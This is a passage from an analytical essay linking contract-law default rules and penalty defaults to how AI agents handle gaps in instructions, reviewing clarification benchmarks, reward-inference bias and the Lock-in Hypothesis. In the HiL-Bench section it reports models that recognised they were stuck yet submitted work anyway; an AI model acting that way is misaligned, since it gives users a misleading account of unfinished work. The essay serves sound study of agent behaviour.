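The standard example of the second ground is *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854). Hadley ran a mill in England and hired Baxendale to carry a broken shaft to a manufacturer, who needed it as a model for a new one. Baxendale delivered it late, and the mill stood idle for five days. The court refused to make Baxendale pay for the lost profits. It limited damages to losses that arise "according to the usual course of things" and losses both parties could be expected to have had in mind when they made the contract. A shipper with unusually high losses can therefore recover them only if she tells the carrier about them beforehand and the carrier accepts the risk.

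An invented example shows what this can achieve. A carrier has 100 customers. Ninety of them lose 100 each if their delivery is late, and the other ten, who are in Hadley's position, lose 1,000 each. The carrier can't tell the two groups apart. With ordinary care, 10 per cent of deliveries are late. Extra care costs 20 per delivery and reduces the risk to 2 per cent. Agreeing on special terms costs 12. Competition keeps the carrier's charges equal to its costs, and the figures leave out the basic cost of carriage.

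Extra care costs 20. It is a waste for a low-loss shipper because it reduces her expected loss only from 10 to 2, but it is well worth the money for a high-loss shipper, whose expected loss falls from 100 to 20.

Suppose first that the carrier is liable for every loss. The average loss is 190, so with ordinary care the carrier expects to pay 19 per delivery. Extra care for everyone would reduce that to 3.80 but cost 20, so the carrier takes ordinary care and charges every customer 19. A high-loss shipper who spoke up would pay 52, made up of 20 for extra care, 20 for the remaining risk and 12 for the special terms. She therefore stays silent and gets full cover for 19. A low-loss shipper could save 9 by agreeing to a lower limit, but the special terms would cost her 12, so she stays silent too.

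Now suppose the law caps the carrier's liability at 100. The carrier charges 10 to anyone who stays silent. A silent high-loss shipper would pay that 10 and bear an expected 90 in uncompensated losses, so she prefers to speak up and pay 52.

| | Full liability | Liability capped at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 90 low-loss shippers | Silent, pays 19 | Silent, pays 10 |
| Each of 10 high-loss shippers | Silent, pays 19 | Speaks up, pays 52 |
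| Deliveries that get extra care | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost | 1,900 | 1,420 |

The cap saves 480 because the ten deliveries that need extra care now get it, and that care is worth 60 per delivery, minus 12 for the special terms. The cap also stops the low-loss shippers from subsidizing the high-loss shippers. Under full liability, the low-loss shippers paid 810 more than their own deliveries cost the carrier.

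Bebchuk and Shavell (1991) studied this choice more generally in *Information and the Scope of Liability for Breach of Contract*. They modelled the same two decisions, whether buyers reveal what performance is worth to them and how much care sellers take, and found that either rule can be better depending on the conditions.

### Are there any penalty defaults?

The cap gives the 90 low-loss shippers full cover at a lower price, because their losses never exceed 100. They would have chosen it if asked, so it is hardly a penalty for them. It looks like a majoritarian default that is inconvenient for the other ten.

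Posner (2006), in *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*, went further and denied that contract law contains any penalty default rules. He called the penalty default "a theoretical curiosity that has no existence in contract doctrine" (quoted in Boardman 2013, *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*). Ayres (2006), in *Ya-Huh*, replied that penalty defaults do exist and should. He was also answering the economist Eric Maskin, who had asked in the same FSU Law Review symposium whether penalty defaults have a theoretical rationale. Ayres took Maskin to be calling them inefficient.

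The shipping example gives Posner's side some support. If 60 of the 100 shippers have high losses, the cap costs 3,520 and full liability costs only 3,280. Under full liability, the 40 low-loss shippers now ask for special terms, because these would cost them 22 in total and the shared price would be almost 33. The carrier therefore learns which shippers have high losses under either rule, and the cheaper rule is the one that fewer shippers have to change. With these figures, the cap is cheaper when fewer than half the shippers have high losses, and full liability is cheaper when more than half do. The argument about information explains why the cap saves so much when high-loss shippers are rare, but following the majority would have led to the same choice of rule every time.

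The zero-quantity rule is a better candidate. Almost nobody who signs a contract for hay wants a quantity of zero, so the rule can't be an estimate of what most parties would have agreed. It does give them a reason to write the quantity down. A sceptic could argue that the rule doesn't fill a gap, because stating a quantity is a condition of having an enforceable contract, like a signature. But the parties would have the same reason to state the quantity in either case, so this is mostly a dispute about labels.

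Boardman offers another candidate for a penalty default, the rule that courts read an ambiguous term against the party who drafted it. Posner had concluded that this rule was not a penalty default, but Boardman argues that in insurance cases many courts apply it as a punishment, to make the insurer write a clearer clause. When policyholders first claimed for lost electronic data, for example, courts had to decide whether data was "tangible property". An insurer that loses such a case can add a clause on data to its next policy.

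Boardman thinks this rule is a real penalty default, but a bad one. Insurers have little reason to escape the penalty if it applies equally to their competitors and they can pass the cost on to customers. Customers are also hard to inform, so the penalty can lead to longer and more precise clauses that may not help them understand their policies. She argues that the rule sometimes even widens the misunderstanding between the insurer and the policyholder.

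### Why a high-risk shipper might stay silent anyway

Adler accepts that a penalty default can be the best rule in principle, but thinks the usual account of *Hadley* makes it look too easy. That account assumes that each shipper knows exactly what a delay would cost her, and that shippers differ only in the size of their losses. But losses are uncertain, and a shipper who risks a large loss may also be more likely to suffer a small one. If she reveals this, the carrier will charge her more for ordinary cover as well as for the extra cover. If she stays silent, safer customers continue to subsidize her, even though the rule caps her damages.

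A small change to the example shows this. Suppose a delay costs a low-loss shipper 100 one time in five and otherwise nothing, while it always costs a high-loss shipper 450. The carrier's expected payment under the cap is 2 for a low-loss shipper and 10 for a high-loss one. If all shippers stay silent, the carrier charges each of them the average, 2.80. A silent high-loss shipper pays that and bears an expected 35 in uncovered losses, for a total of 37.80. If she speaks up, she pays 20 for extra care, 9 for the remaining risk and 12 for special terms, a total of 41, so she stays silent.

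Yet speaking up would have been better overall, because her delivery costs 45 in expected losses if she stays silent and 41 if she speaks up. She ignores part of that difference because the other shippers pay 7.20 of her costs.

Adler points out that if high-risk shippers would stay silent under either rule, full liability may be better, because the carrier would then consider everyone's full losses when choosing its level of care. A lawmaker can't easily find out whether they would, since that depends on the whole range of losses each kind of shipper might suffer. Choosing a rule is even harder when some high-risk shippers speak up and others don't.

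The law could instead award every silent shipper a fixed sum for a delay, equal to a low-risk shipper's average loss. That would remove the subsidy, because a high-risk shipper could no longer collect more often than the rest. But it would give shippers who had lost nothing a reason to invent a breach, and would leave others with too little to cover their losses.

### Cola, cake and pens

Before the dispute over whether penalty defaults exist, Posner raised a more practical objection to economic models of *Hadley*. He doubted that anyone could measure how much buyers value performance or add up all the other effects that matter. Ayres answered in *Valuing Modern Contract Scholarship* that lawmakers can reasonably judge which problem matters most in a particular setting, and that he and Posner disagreed largely about empirical questions.

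Filler and Geis (2004), in *Empirically Assessing Hadley V. Baxendale*, tried to settle part of this question with marketing research data on what people would pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a piece of pound cake and an ergonomic pen. Geis (2005) published a version under the same title, in which he estimated how buyers' valuations of each product were distributed. He then compared the *Hadley* rule with full liability using Monte Carlo simulations, which repeat a calculation many times with randomly drawn values. The *Hadley* rule did better in all three markets.

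Geis qualifies this result in four ways. The *Hadley* rule loses its advantage if high-value buyers are much more likely to suffer the unusual losses, which is close to Adler's point. It also does worse if low-value buyers get most of the benefit of revealing information, or if it costs high-value buyers much more to agree on special terms. Finally, the model assumes perfect competition. In the original shipping example, a carrier without competitors could charge a high-loss shipper almost 88 for care and cover that cost the carrier 40, and she would still be slightly better off than if she had stayed silent. If she expected the carrier to raise its price further once it knew how much she depended on it, she might prefer to say nothing.

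This test shows that one of the quantities Posner thought unobtainable can at least be estimated. It is weaker evidence about contracts like Hadley's. The price someone would pay for a can of cola reveals little about what a firm loses when a machine part arrives late, and people don't negotiate damages clauses when they buy a piece of cake. The other figures in the simulations also rest partly on assumptions.

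There are options between a low cap and no cap. In the 2006 symposium, Oren Bar-Gill calculated the best cap for a market with many kinds of buyers and competing sellers. When communication is easy, the best cap is well above the average buyer's loss, so that only buyers with exceptional losses need to speak up. It is higher still if buyers are similar to each other, and lower if sellers have better technology for performing on time.

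### An agent that can ask

People who instruct an AI agent rarely have the shipper's reason for hiding information. They want the agent to do the job properly, and they leave things out because they forgot them, thought them obvious or never knew them. They are more like the parties who didn't write down a quantity, since the information is easy for them to supply and hard for someone else to reconstruct.

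An agent that notices a gap has three main options. It can guess what most users would want, which is the majoritarian approach. It can stop until the user says more, which resembles the zero-quantity rule. Or it can ask a specific question and then continue. A court learns of the gap too late to ask such a question, but the agent can ask while the user still wants to give a helpful answer.

A simple calculation shows when a question is worthwhile. If p is the chance that the agent's guess is wrong, L is the cost of a wrong guess, k is the chance that the user knows the answer, and q is the cost of interrupting her, the agent should ask when:

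k × p × L > q

Suppose an agent's guess has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, a wrong guess would waste an hour, and the user knows the answer half the time. Asking the user would save three minutes on average, so it is worthwhile if answering takes one minute. If the agent could find the answer in the project's files in a few seconds, it should look there first. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues) separates uncertainty about what the user wants from the model's uncertainty about its own predictions. Asking the user mainly helps with the first kind.

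### Do agents ask when they need to?

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Ambig-SWE* with 500 real software problems from SWE-Bench Verified, which human reviewers had already checked for completeness. A language model shortened each description, removing much of the detail. Agents got the original description in the full condition, only the short one in the hidden condition, and the short one plus a simulated user they could question in the interaction condition. The simulated user had the original description and knew which files needed changing. When asked for anything else, it replied that it didn't have the information.

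When the researchers required agents to ask questions, every model solved significantly more problems than in the hidden condition, by up to 74 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89 per cent of the performance it achieved when given the full description, compared with 59 per cent for DeepSeek-v2 and 54 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. But the models almost never asked questions unless explicitly prompted to.

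In a second test, the researchers gave agents either the full or the short description and let them decide whether to ask questions. The table shows the percentage of cases in which they asked, both when the prompt merely allowed questions and when it described questions as critical to success.

| Model | Prompt allows questions: short description | Prompt allows questions: full description | Prompt urges questions: short description | Prompt urges questions: full description |
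|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 8 | 82 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19 | 0 | 90 | 36 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3 | 0 | 34 | 6 |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 69 | 30 | 6 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43 | 46 | 94 | 93 |

When the prompt strongly urged the models to ask questions, only Claude Sonnet 4 got better at telling the two kinds of description apart without asking more unnecessary questions. Llama asked almost everyone, and Qwen asked nobody. These are old models, and the test counted only questions in the first three turns, so it would miss an agent that found a gap later.

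The better agents also asked better questions. The two Claude Sonnet models explored the code first and then asked roughly four questions per problem, mostly about how the program should behave. Qwen asked roughly six, including some that the code would have answered. When the simulated user told Qwen which files to change, it often searched for them again.

### Gaps that appear halfway through

Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) designed the tasks in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* so that guessing would be almost useless. They added three to five obstacles, called blockers, to each of 150 software tasks and 150 database tasks. Some blockers are missing facts. For example, a question asks about "quick pit stops" in motor racing, but nothing defines how short a quick stop is. Others are ambiguous requests or contradictions, such as a request for figures on northern Californian schools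 that names southern ones.

An agent can call a tool that stands in for a knowledgeable colleague. The tool gives the missing information only if the question is about a specific blocker, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The researchers kept a task only if reference models almost always failed it without the tool and at least one model usually succeeded when given all the answers. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed in at least one of three attempts.

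| Model | Database, all answers given | Database, agent must ask | Software, all answers given | Software, agent must ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

The scoring is strict, since an agent has to resolve every blocker to pass. Claude Opus 4.6 found 61 per cent of the blockers in database tasks. If it found each one independently with that probability, it would find all four in a typical task 14 per cent of the time, and would do so at least once in three attempts about 36 per cent of the time. Its actual score was close to 36 per cent. Still, no model found even 40 per cent of the blockers in software tasks, where an agent can draw on general engineering habits to make a plausible guess about almost anything.

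The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing and worked confidently from a false belief. Claude noticed more often, but in 45 per cent of what Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, it recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. Gemini asked broad questions on database tasks, only 36 per cent of which were relevant. All four models date from early 2026 or before, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

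Trinh and colleagues also measured how much an agent could have asked at the start. When Claude saw only the description of a database task, without access to the database, the share of blockers it found fell from 61 to 11 per cent. Most of the blockers became visible only during the work. A user writing the instruction would probably have missed many of them too, so a rule that punished her for an incomplete instruction would have achieved little.

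### Training an agent to speak up

HiL-Bench scores questions on two measures, the share of blockers the agent resolves (recall) and the share of its questions that are relevant (precision). It combines them as follows:

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asks 50 questions, four of them relevant, and resolves four of five blockers has 80 per cent recall but only 8 per cent precision, so it scores just 14.5 per cent. The formula therefore penalises asking about everything as well as asking about nothing.

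The researchers used a related reward to train Qwen3 32B, a fairly small model. The model earned 0.3 for a question about a blocker and lost 0.1 for an irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned the share of blockers it had found, so each blocker in a task with four added another 0.25. In such a task, a question is worth asking if it has more than about a 15 per cent chance of finding a new blocker. Whoever sets the rewards is therefore deciding how much weight to give the user's attention, and a busy user might want a higher threshold.

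After training, the model asked better questions and completed more new tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa. This suggests the model learned something general about noticing when it lacked information, although the researchers tested only 30 new tasks in each field.

The training reward pushes the agent, which lacks the information, to ask for it, whereas the law in *Hadley* pushes the party who has the information to volunteer it. Putting the pressure on the agent seems right, because the agent is usually the first to find out that a question matters.

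### Separating the doubt from the work

In *Ask or Assume?* (2026), Edwards and Schuster divided the job between two agents. One navigates the project and edits the code, while the other monitors the record of that work for signs that the instruction left something out. They tested the pair on a version of SWE-bench Verified with incomplete descriptions. *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), an article for software developers, reports the detailed results for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

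| Arrangement | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Incomplete description, no questions | 54.8% |
| Incomplete description, one agent that may ask | 61.2% |
| Incomplete description, a separate agent watches for gaps | 69.4% |
| Full description | 70.4% |

The pair asked questions on 68.8 per cent of the problems, about three per problem. On the rest it solved 76.9 per cent, almost the same as the silent agent's 77.6 per cent, so it lost very little by not asking. It follows that on the problems where the pair did ask, the silent agent would have solved only about 44 per cent, while the pair solved 66 per cent. The pair therefore asked mostly where questions helped.

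Timing probably mattered as well. The single agent asked 44 per cent of its questions late in the work, after it had committed to an approach, whereas the pair asked 85 per cent of its questions in the early and middle stages.

These results look much better than HiL-Bench's, but the two experiments removed different amounts of information. Even without asking, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved more than half of Edwards and Schuster's problems, so much of what the descriptions left out must have been recoverable from the code or unnecessary. *ClarEval* (2026) is closer to HiL-Bench. It instructed a model to rewrite short programming problems so that nobody could solve them correctly without asking. It reports a baseline success rate of 8.9 per cent on the ambiguous versions and 89.0 per cent after full clarification, but the first figure mostly confirms that the rewriting worked.

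### Does the user know what silence means?

A penalty default gives people a reason to speak up only if they know about it. If none of the ten high-loss shippers had heard of the cap, they would stay silent, and the total cost would return to 1,900. They would also bear most of their own losses instead of sharing them with everyone else. Each high-loss shipper who learns about the cap and speaks up reduces the total by 48.

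Merchants who ship goods every week, or their lawyers, will probably learn the rule. A person who types a request into an AI agent may not know how it fills gaps. If the agent chooses the most cautious reading without telling her, and leaves old files in place because she didn't say which to delete, she may not find out until the disk is full. The penalty then falls on her without informing anyone. Adler mentions another use of penalty defaults that fits this situation better, setting the rule against whichever party knows the law so that this party has to explain it to the other. Ayres and Gertner's example was a rule set against an estate agent instead of the person selling a house. With an AI agent, the developer is the informed party, and the equivalent rule would require the agent to tell the user what it will assume if she doesn't answer.

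A direct question avoids most of the problem, because it tells the user that a choice exists. In the shipping example, the carrier could print a box on its order form for customers who would lose more than 100. If ticking the box replaced the negotiation over special terms, and reading it cost every customer q, the total would be:

1,300 + 100q

This is cheaper than the cap's 1,420 if reading the box costs less than 1.20 per customer, and it works even for shippers who have never heard of *Hadley*. But all 100 customers now have to read a question that matters to only ten of them, whereas under the cap the other 90 never have to think about it.

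### What do questions cost?

AI agents face the same trade-off. When Edwards and Schuster's pair of agents used Kimi K2.6 instead of Claude, it asked questions on 87 per cent of problems and averaged almost nine questions on each of those, about three times as many as with Claude. Both versions solved 69.4 per cent of the problems. If each answer takes a minute, the user spends about six extra minutes on every problem that prompts questions, for no measurable benefit.

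None of these experiments directly includes that burden. The simulated users answer at once and don't get bored, and Vijayvargiya and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may be more cooperative than real people. After eight pointless questions, a real user may skim the ninth or tell the agent to stop asking, and so miss the one that mattered. The value of each question therefore depends partly on how many others the agent asks, which the formula above leaves out.

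### When the user has no answer

Penalty defaults and questions both depend on somebody having the missing information. The rule in *Hadley* works because a mill owner knows that his mill has stopped. It would not have helped the owner of Hart's power plant, who could not have told the mine to limit ash because nobody yet knew that ash would matter.

HiL-Bench excludes this possibility, since its simulated colleague has the answer to every blocker. In *Ambig-SWE*, DeepSeek-v2 wasted many of its turns on detailed implementation questions that the simulated user couldn't answer. The users that Liu and colleagues simulated in TiGanEval could report that a customer had paid twice, but not the rule that would prevent it, so an agent that waited for them to supply the rule would never get it.

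When the user doesn't know the answer to a question, the agent can often ask about something she does know. She may not know how a payment module should handle a lost response, for example, but she can say whether charging a customer twice is worse than missing a sale. If she doesn't know that either, the agent has to choose for itself. If it can easily undo the change, it can pick the most likely option and tell her what it assumed. If it is about to delete the only copy of a file, it should leave the file alone until somebody finds out whether it should be deleted.

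## Does filling gaps from existing practice make that practice harder to change?

An agent that leaves a file alone until somebody decides what to do with it preserves the existing arrangement, and so does a court that fills a gap in a contract with trade custom. A single decision of either kind matters little. But if courts and machines regularly treat existing practice as the norm, they may entrench it, making it harder to change.

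A practice may become entrenched for several reasons, and a remedy for one may not address another. People may value a term more because it is the default. They may worry about how asking to change it will look, or prefer wording whose effect in court they know. Others may also treat their caution as evidence of what the norm requires.

### Wanting what is already there

Economic arguments about default rules mostly assume that people want the same terms whatever the default is. Korobkin (1998), in *The Status Quo Bias and Contract Default Rules*, tested this assumption on 151 first-year law students at the University of Illinois. Each student played a lawyer advising NextDay, an overnight courier, on its contract with a mail-order company. Korobkin varied which term the law would supply if the contract didn't address a point.

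One scenario was based on *Hadley v Baxendale*. NextDay wanted to pay only for foreseeable losses, and its accountants were 95 per cent sure that full liability would cost it up to $10 more per parcel. Some students learned that the law already limited NextDay's liability, and named the lowest price at which it should give up the limit. Others learned that the law imposed full liability, and named the highest price NextDay should pay for the limit. Both groups were pricing the difference between limited and full liability, so their averages should have been about equal. A second scenario used the same design for events that make delivery impossible.

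| Protection for NextDay | Average price to give it up, when the law supplies it | Average price to obtain it, when the law does not |
|---|---|---|
| No liability for unforeseeable losses | $6.96 per parcel | $4.46 per parcel |
| No damages when delivery is impossible | $302,000 | $78,000 |

The students had no cost estimate for impossible deliveries, but they knew that NextDay would earn about $400,000 a year in profit from the contract. Those who already had the protection wanted about three quarters of a year's profit to give it up.

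Korobkin then matched every asking price with every offer to see how many pairs of lawyers would agree to replace the default. If defaults had no effect on what people wanted, about half the pairs should have agreed. Only 30 per cent agreed when the term dealt with unforeseeable losses, and 22 per cent when it dealt with impossible deliveries.

He also asked students who should pay the lawyers if the two companies went to court. When the law made each side pay its own lawyers, 59 per cent wanted to keep that rule. When the law made the loser pay for both sides, 72 per cent wanted to keep that one. These groups had only 17 and 18 students, and a direct comparison falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the effect is real, a lawmaker could adopt either rule, find that most people wanted to keep it, and conclude that the choice had been right.

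The effort of negotiating can't explain the results, because the students were already discussing the terms and a change would have taken no extra work. A more promising explanation, according to Korobkin, is loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than one enjoys gaining it. Sunstein (2002), in *Switching the Default Rule*, reports a similar effect in a survey of law students about vacation time. *Old Habits Are Hard to Change*, a case study of Israeli property contracts, cites research suggesting that such biases also make people reluctant to change terms that are merely customary.

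An earlier experiment by Stewart Schwab found no clear effect. Students negotiated over whether a company could move work to non-union plants. Changing the default raised the share of teams that agreed to a relocation clause from 51.9 to 57.4 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But Schwab had told each negotiator how many points every outcome was worth. The two sets of results are consistent if defaults mainly influence people who have to guess the value of a term. Most people who sign contracts have to guess, although experienced commercial lawyers may guess better than first-year students advising an imaginary client.

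If Korobkin is right, penalty defaults are less useful than they seemed in the shipping example. The unwelcome term is meant to make the shipper speak up, but the shipper may come to accept it instead.

### How a request for change looks

*On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (Ben-Shahar and Pottow, 2006) focuses more on the other party's reaction. Its argument covers business customs as well as legal rules, as Takeo Sakai explains in a 2009 review for the *Japanese Journal of Labour Studies*. In one of its examples, athletes' contracts normally guarantee some pay after an injury, and a player offers to go without the guarantee. The team might conclude that he rarely gets hurt, but it might also worry that he won't play at full effort.

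Ben-Shahar and Pottow attribute this worry to a fear of the unknown. People generally prefer a risk they can estimate to one they can't, and an unusual proposal from a stranger is hard to interpret. Someone who expects the other party to worry may accept a poor term even when a better one would cost nothing to write.

The effect reinforces itself, because a request looks more suspicious the fewer people make it. A supplier might know, for example, that 5 per cent of buyers cause trouble and that all of them ask to change a certain clause. If 1 per cent of the other buyers also ask, a buyer who asks has an 84 per cent chance of being a troublemaker. If half of the others ask, the chance is under 10 per cent. An ordinary buyer with a good reason to change the clause is therefore better off keeping quiet when few others ask, which keeps such requests rare.

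The evidence for this account is weaker than Korobkin's. Ben-Shahar and Pottow draw on survey research about employers in California and Virginia, whose courts differ in how far they protect employees from dismissal when the contract doesn't address it. If one state's default were more efficient, fewer employers there should have contracted out of it, but the opt-out rates didn't differ. Sakai cautions that the data are limited. Employers in the two states might also have wanted different things.

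Ben-Shahar and Pottow are more hopeful than Korobkin about penalty defaults. They expect that if the penalty is severe enough, many people will ask for a different term, and asking will then no longer look strange.

### Wording that courts have already tested

A familiar clause also has the advantage that lawyers know how courts will interpret it. Charles Goetz and Robert Scott developed this point in *The Limits of Expanded Choice* (1985). They argue that courts make the effect of unusual wording even harder to predict when they interpret it in light of the standard terms the parties were trying to replace.

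Suppose a new clause would be worth $100 more than the standard one to each of 1,000 pairs of firms, but has a 5 per cent chance of being misread, at a cost of $3,000. The expected cost of a misreading is $150, which exceeds the $100 gain, so no pair wants to use the clause first. Once a court had confirmed the clause's meaning, the 1,000 pairs could gain $100,000 between them, but the pair that took the risk would get only $100 of that.

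In *Path Dependence in Corporate Contracting*, Kahan and Klausner group this explanation with two others, herd behaviour and cognitive biases. If the usual clause fails, a lawyer who copied it can at least point out that everyone else used it. Kahan and Klausner's 1997 study of bond contracts, *Standardization and Innovation in Corporate Contracting*, found patterns consistent with a clause becoming more valuable as more firms use it.

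Inertia may matter more than any of these calculations. In *Stickiness and Incomplete Contracts*, Nyarko (2021) used automated text analysis of half a million contracts to study why so many, even between sophisticated companies, have no clause on how to resolve disputes. Whether a contract had one depended almost exclusively on the template used for the first draft. Nyarko found no evidence that lawyers negotiated over including such a clause, or that law firms revised their templates when the costs and benefits changed. Lawyers who were weighing the safety of tested wording would presumably have done both.

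Official rules can be just as slow to change. Schwartz and Scott observe that industry groups rapidly updated the specialised statutes they cared about, such as those on secured credit, though in their own interest. The bodies responsible for general contract law lack the capacity to update it as quickly. A drafter who turns today's custom into a general rule may therefore preserve it after merchants have dropped it.

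### When caution becomes proof

*Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Gibson, 2007) uses a documentary shoot in Cleveland to show how careful behaviour can change the law without any new statute or court decision. The documentary maker films a homeless former factory worker singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song. The man is holding a copy of *Newsweek*, and the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame is visible behind him. American copyright covers the song, the magazine's cover photograph and the building, but fair use allows some copying without permission.

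Whether copying is fair depends above all on whether it harms the copyright owner's market. That test is circular, because the owner has a market to lose only if people need permission. Courts try to avoid this by asking whether owners already license that kind of use or are likely to start. As a result, when one filmmaker buys a licence, the purchase becomes evidence about whether later filmmakers need one.

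*Rights Accretion Redux* (Gibson 2020) illustrates the process with round figures. A filmmaker has an 80 per cent chance of winning a fair use case but buys a licence to be safe. Others do the same, and within a few years there is an active licensing market. By then the chance of winning is only 20 per cent. Uses that were once certain to be fair now have about an 80 per cent chance, so filmmakers begin to buy licences for those too.

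This can happen without anyone being timid or greedy. If a licence costs $5,000 and losing in court would cost $200,000, a 20 per cent risk of losing means an expected loss of $40,000, before legal fees. Gibson initially put more weight on risk aversion, but later called this a mistake. Legal fees, damages and the threat of an injunction that halts the film would lead many people to buy a licence even if they didn't mind risk.

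Gibson's percentages are illustrations, and he doesn't count how many uses the law has reclassified this way. His comparison with patents gives the argument some support. Patent law doesn't use licences to define the overall reach of a patent, and judges in patent cases are more sceptical about what licences prove. Gibson sees no systematic expansion of patent rights, even though inventors also buy licences out of caution.

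The *Nanakuli* decision shows how the same thing could happen with trade usage, although there the evidence came from generosity. Because suppliers had kept their old prices for contractors, a jury could find that Shell owed Nanakuli the old price. A supplier who knows about the case may refuse such favours, or may grant them because it believes it has to. If it grants them for that reason, its conduct becomes further evidence of the usage, even though the usage is no longer what the supplier would have chosen.

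An AI agent could create a similar loop within one software project. Suppose 60 files handle errors in an old way and 40 in a new way that the maintainers prefer. If an agent copies the more common pattern into 100 new files, the next agent to look for the project's conventions will find the old pattern in 80 per cent of the files, up from 60 per cent.

### Why an inferred reward favours the present

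RLSP, the algorithm that infers Alice's preferences from the room she left behind, has a more direct bias towards keeping things as they are. It treats the room as the result of Alice's choices, so the reward it infers usually scores the present state very highly. A robot that followed only that reward would often do nothing.

The robot is biased towards continuing what people were already doing, which does not always mean inaction. In the apples world, for example, it went on picking apples. This bias is a problem when people have just asked for something else.

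In an invented example, Alice used to stack boxes by the window but now wants them by the door. The robot's inferred reward gives 2 points for boxes by the window and subtracts 1.2 for a broken vase. Carrying out her new instruction earns λ points, plus another λ/2 if the robot saves time by going through the vase. The robot moves the boxes only if λ is above 2, and it breaks the vase if λ is above 2.4. The designer has to choose a λ between these limits without knowing what they are.

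The proposal in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* to drop Alice's old task and keep only her standing constraints would change the sum to:

θ_final = θ_frame + λ θ_spec

θ_frame holds only the weights on constraints. The name comes from the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI about having to specify what stays the same as well as what changes. With the weight on boxes by the window gone, the robot moves the boxes and spares the vase for any λ between 0 and 2.4.

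The paper doesn't give a method for separating the two. Keeping only what people with different tasks had in common would stop the robot from defending Alice's last project, but people can also share a bad habit. If everyone in an office walks around a pile of boxes that blocks the fire exit, leaving the pile alone looks like a constraint they all respected. Asking Alice would help only if someone noticed there was a reason to ask about the pile.

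Robots could also strengthen the apparent evidence for a norm by following it. In the vase example, Alice's five trips past an intact vase raised the probability that she cared about it to 97 per cent. Now a robot makes five more trips, avoiding the vase each time. A second robot that assumes Alice made all ten trips will calculate a probability of 99.9 per cent, although she has provided no new evidence.

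### The Lock-in Hypothesis

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied this kind of double counting between people and language models. A model learns what people believe and repeats it to them. People treat its answers as independent confirmation and hold their beliefs more strongly, and developers then train the next version on those beliefs. Qiu and colleagues hypothesise that this loop will eventually lead a population to settle on false beliefs that later evidence can hardly change.

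In their mathematical model, N − 1 people and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Each person makes noisy measurements, hears the AI's current estimate and combines the two. The AI has no measurements of its own and only combines what people report. It gives each person's reported confidence a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's a weight of λ₂. (These weights have nothing to do with the λ in RLSP.) The outcome depends on the following product:

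r = (N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

r is the factor by which confidence grows or shrinks as it travels from the AI to the people and back. At r = 0.9, each echo is smaller than the one before, and all of them together, including the original, add up to ten times the original amount. People become overconfident for a while, but new measurements eventually correct them. At r = 1.1, an echo is about 117 times its original size after 50 round trips. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate and can't keep up, so whatever errors people made early on become permanent.

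It takes little trust to reach this point. With 100 people, r exceeds 1 once both weights exceed 0.1. Qiu and colleagues point out that people would probably trust each report less as the group grew, so a large population doesn't automatically cross the threshold. They also proved only that the group's final belief will not be exactly right. The error could be tiny, and the theorem gives no estimate of its size.

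The model leaves out fact-checking, conversations between people and anything the AI learns from other sources. It also concerns a quantity that has a true value, and a custom may not have one. But an accidental majority for one custom could come to look like a firm consensus in the same way.

Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which 100 copies of a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played people with opinions taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert, who read all their opinions and sent back a summary. On each of four topics, the group's opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On the legacy of the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg, the average rose from near the middle to around 0.9. The instructions told the simulated people how far to trust the expert, and nobody received outside evidence, so real people could well behave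 differently.

To get evidence from actual users, they analyzed WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a third-party website over a year. They measured how varied the concepts in people's messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. This variety declined over time in messages to GPT-4 but increased in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo.

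The more informative test was whether the trend changed suddenly when the website switched to a newer version of a model. Other influences on what people write about usually change gradually, so a sharp bend at a switch suggests the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned significantly downwards at all three switches. One of the three results was much weaker on most of the alternative measures, and on one of those it was in the opposite direction. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures indicated a loss of variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

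Qiu and colleagues call this early-stage evidence and aren't sure why the drops occurred. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides having learned from more recent users. If it were better at coding or worse at discussing religion, people might change what they asked about without any feedback loop. A loss of variety is also much weaker than lock-in, which has to be irreversible.

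A randomised experiment would be more convincing, and Qiu and colleagues suggest one in which a browser extension alters a chatbot's answers for some users. No study from 2026 seems to have tried this or repeated their analysis on newer models. The WildChat results come from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that are several generations old.

### The case for deferring to practice

Entrenchment would matter less if existing practices were usually good, and there is reason to expect that many are. Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, and that no central authority could collect it. A practice can reflect such knowledge even if nobody who follows it can explain why it works. For example, a payment script may wait ten seconds between requests for no apparent reason, and an agent that removes the delay may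 discover that the bank blocks customers who send requests faster.

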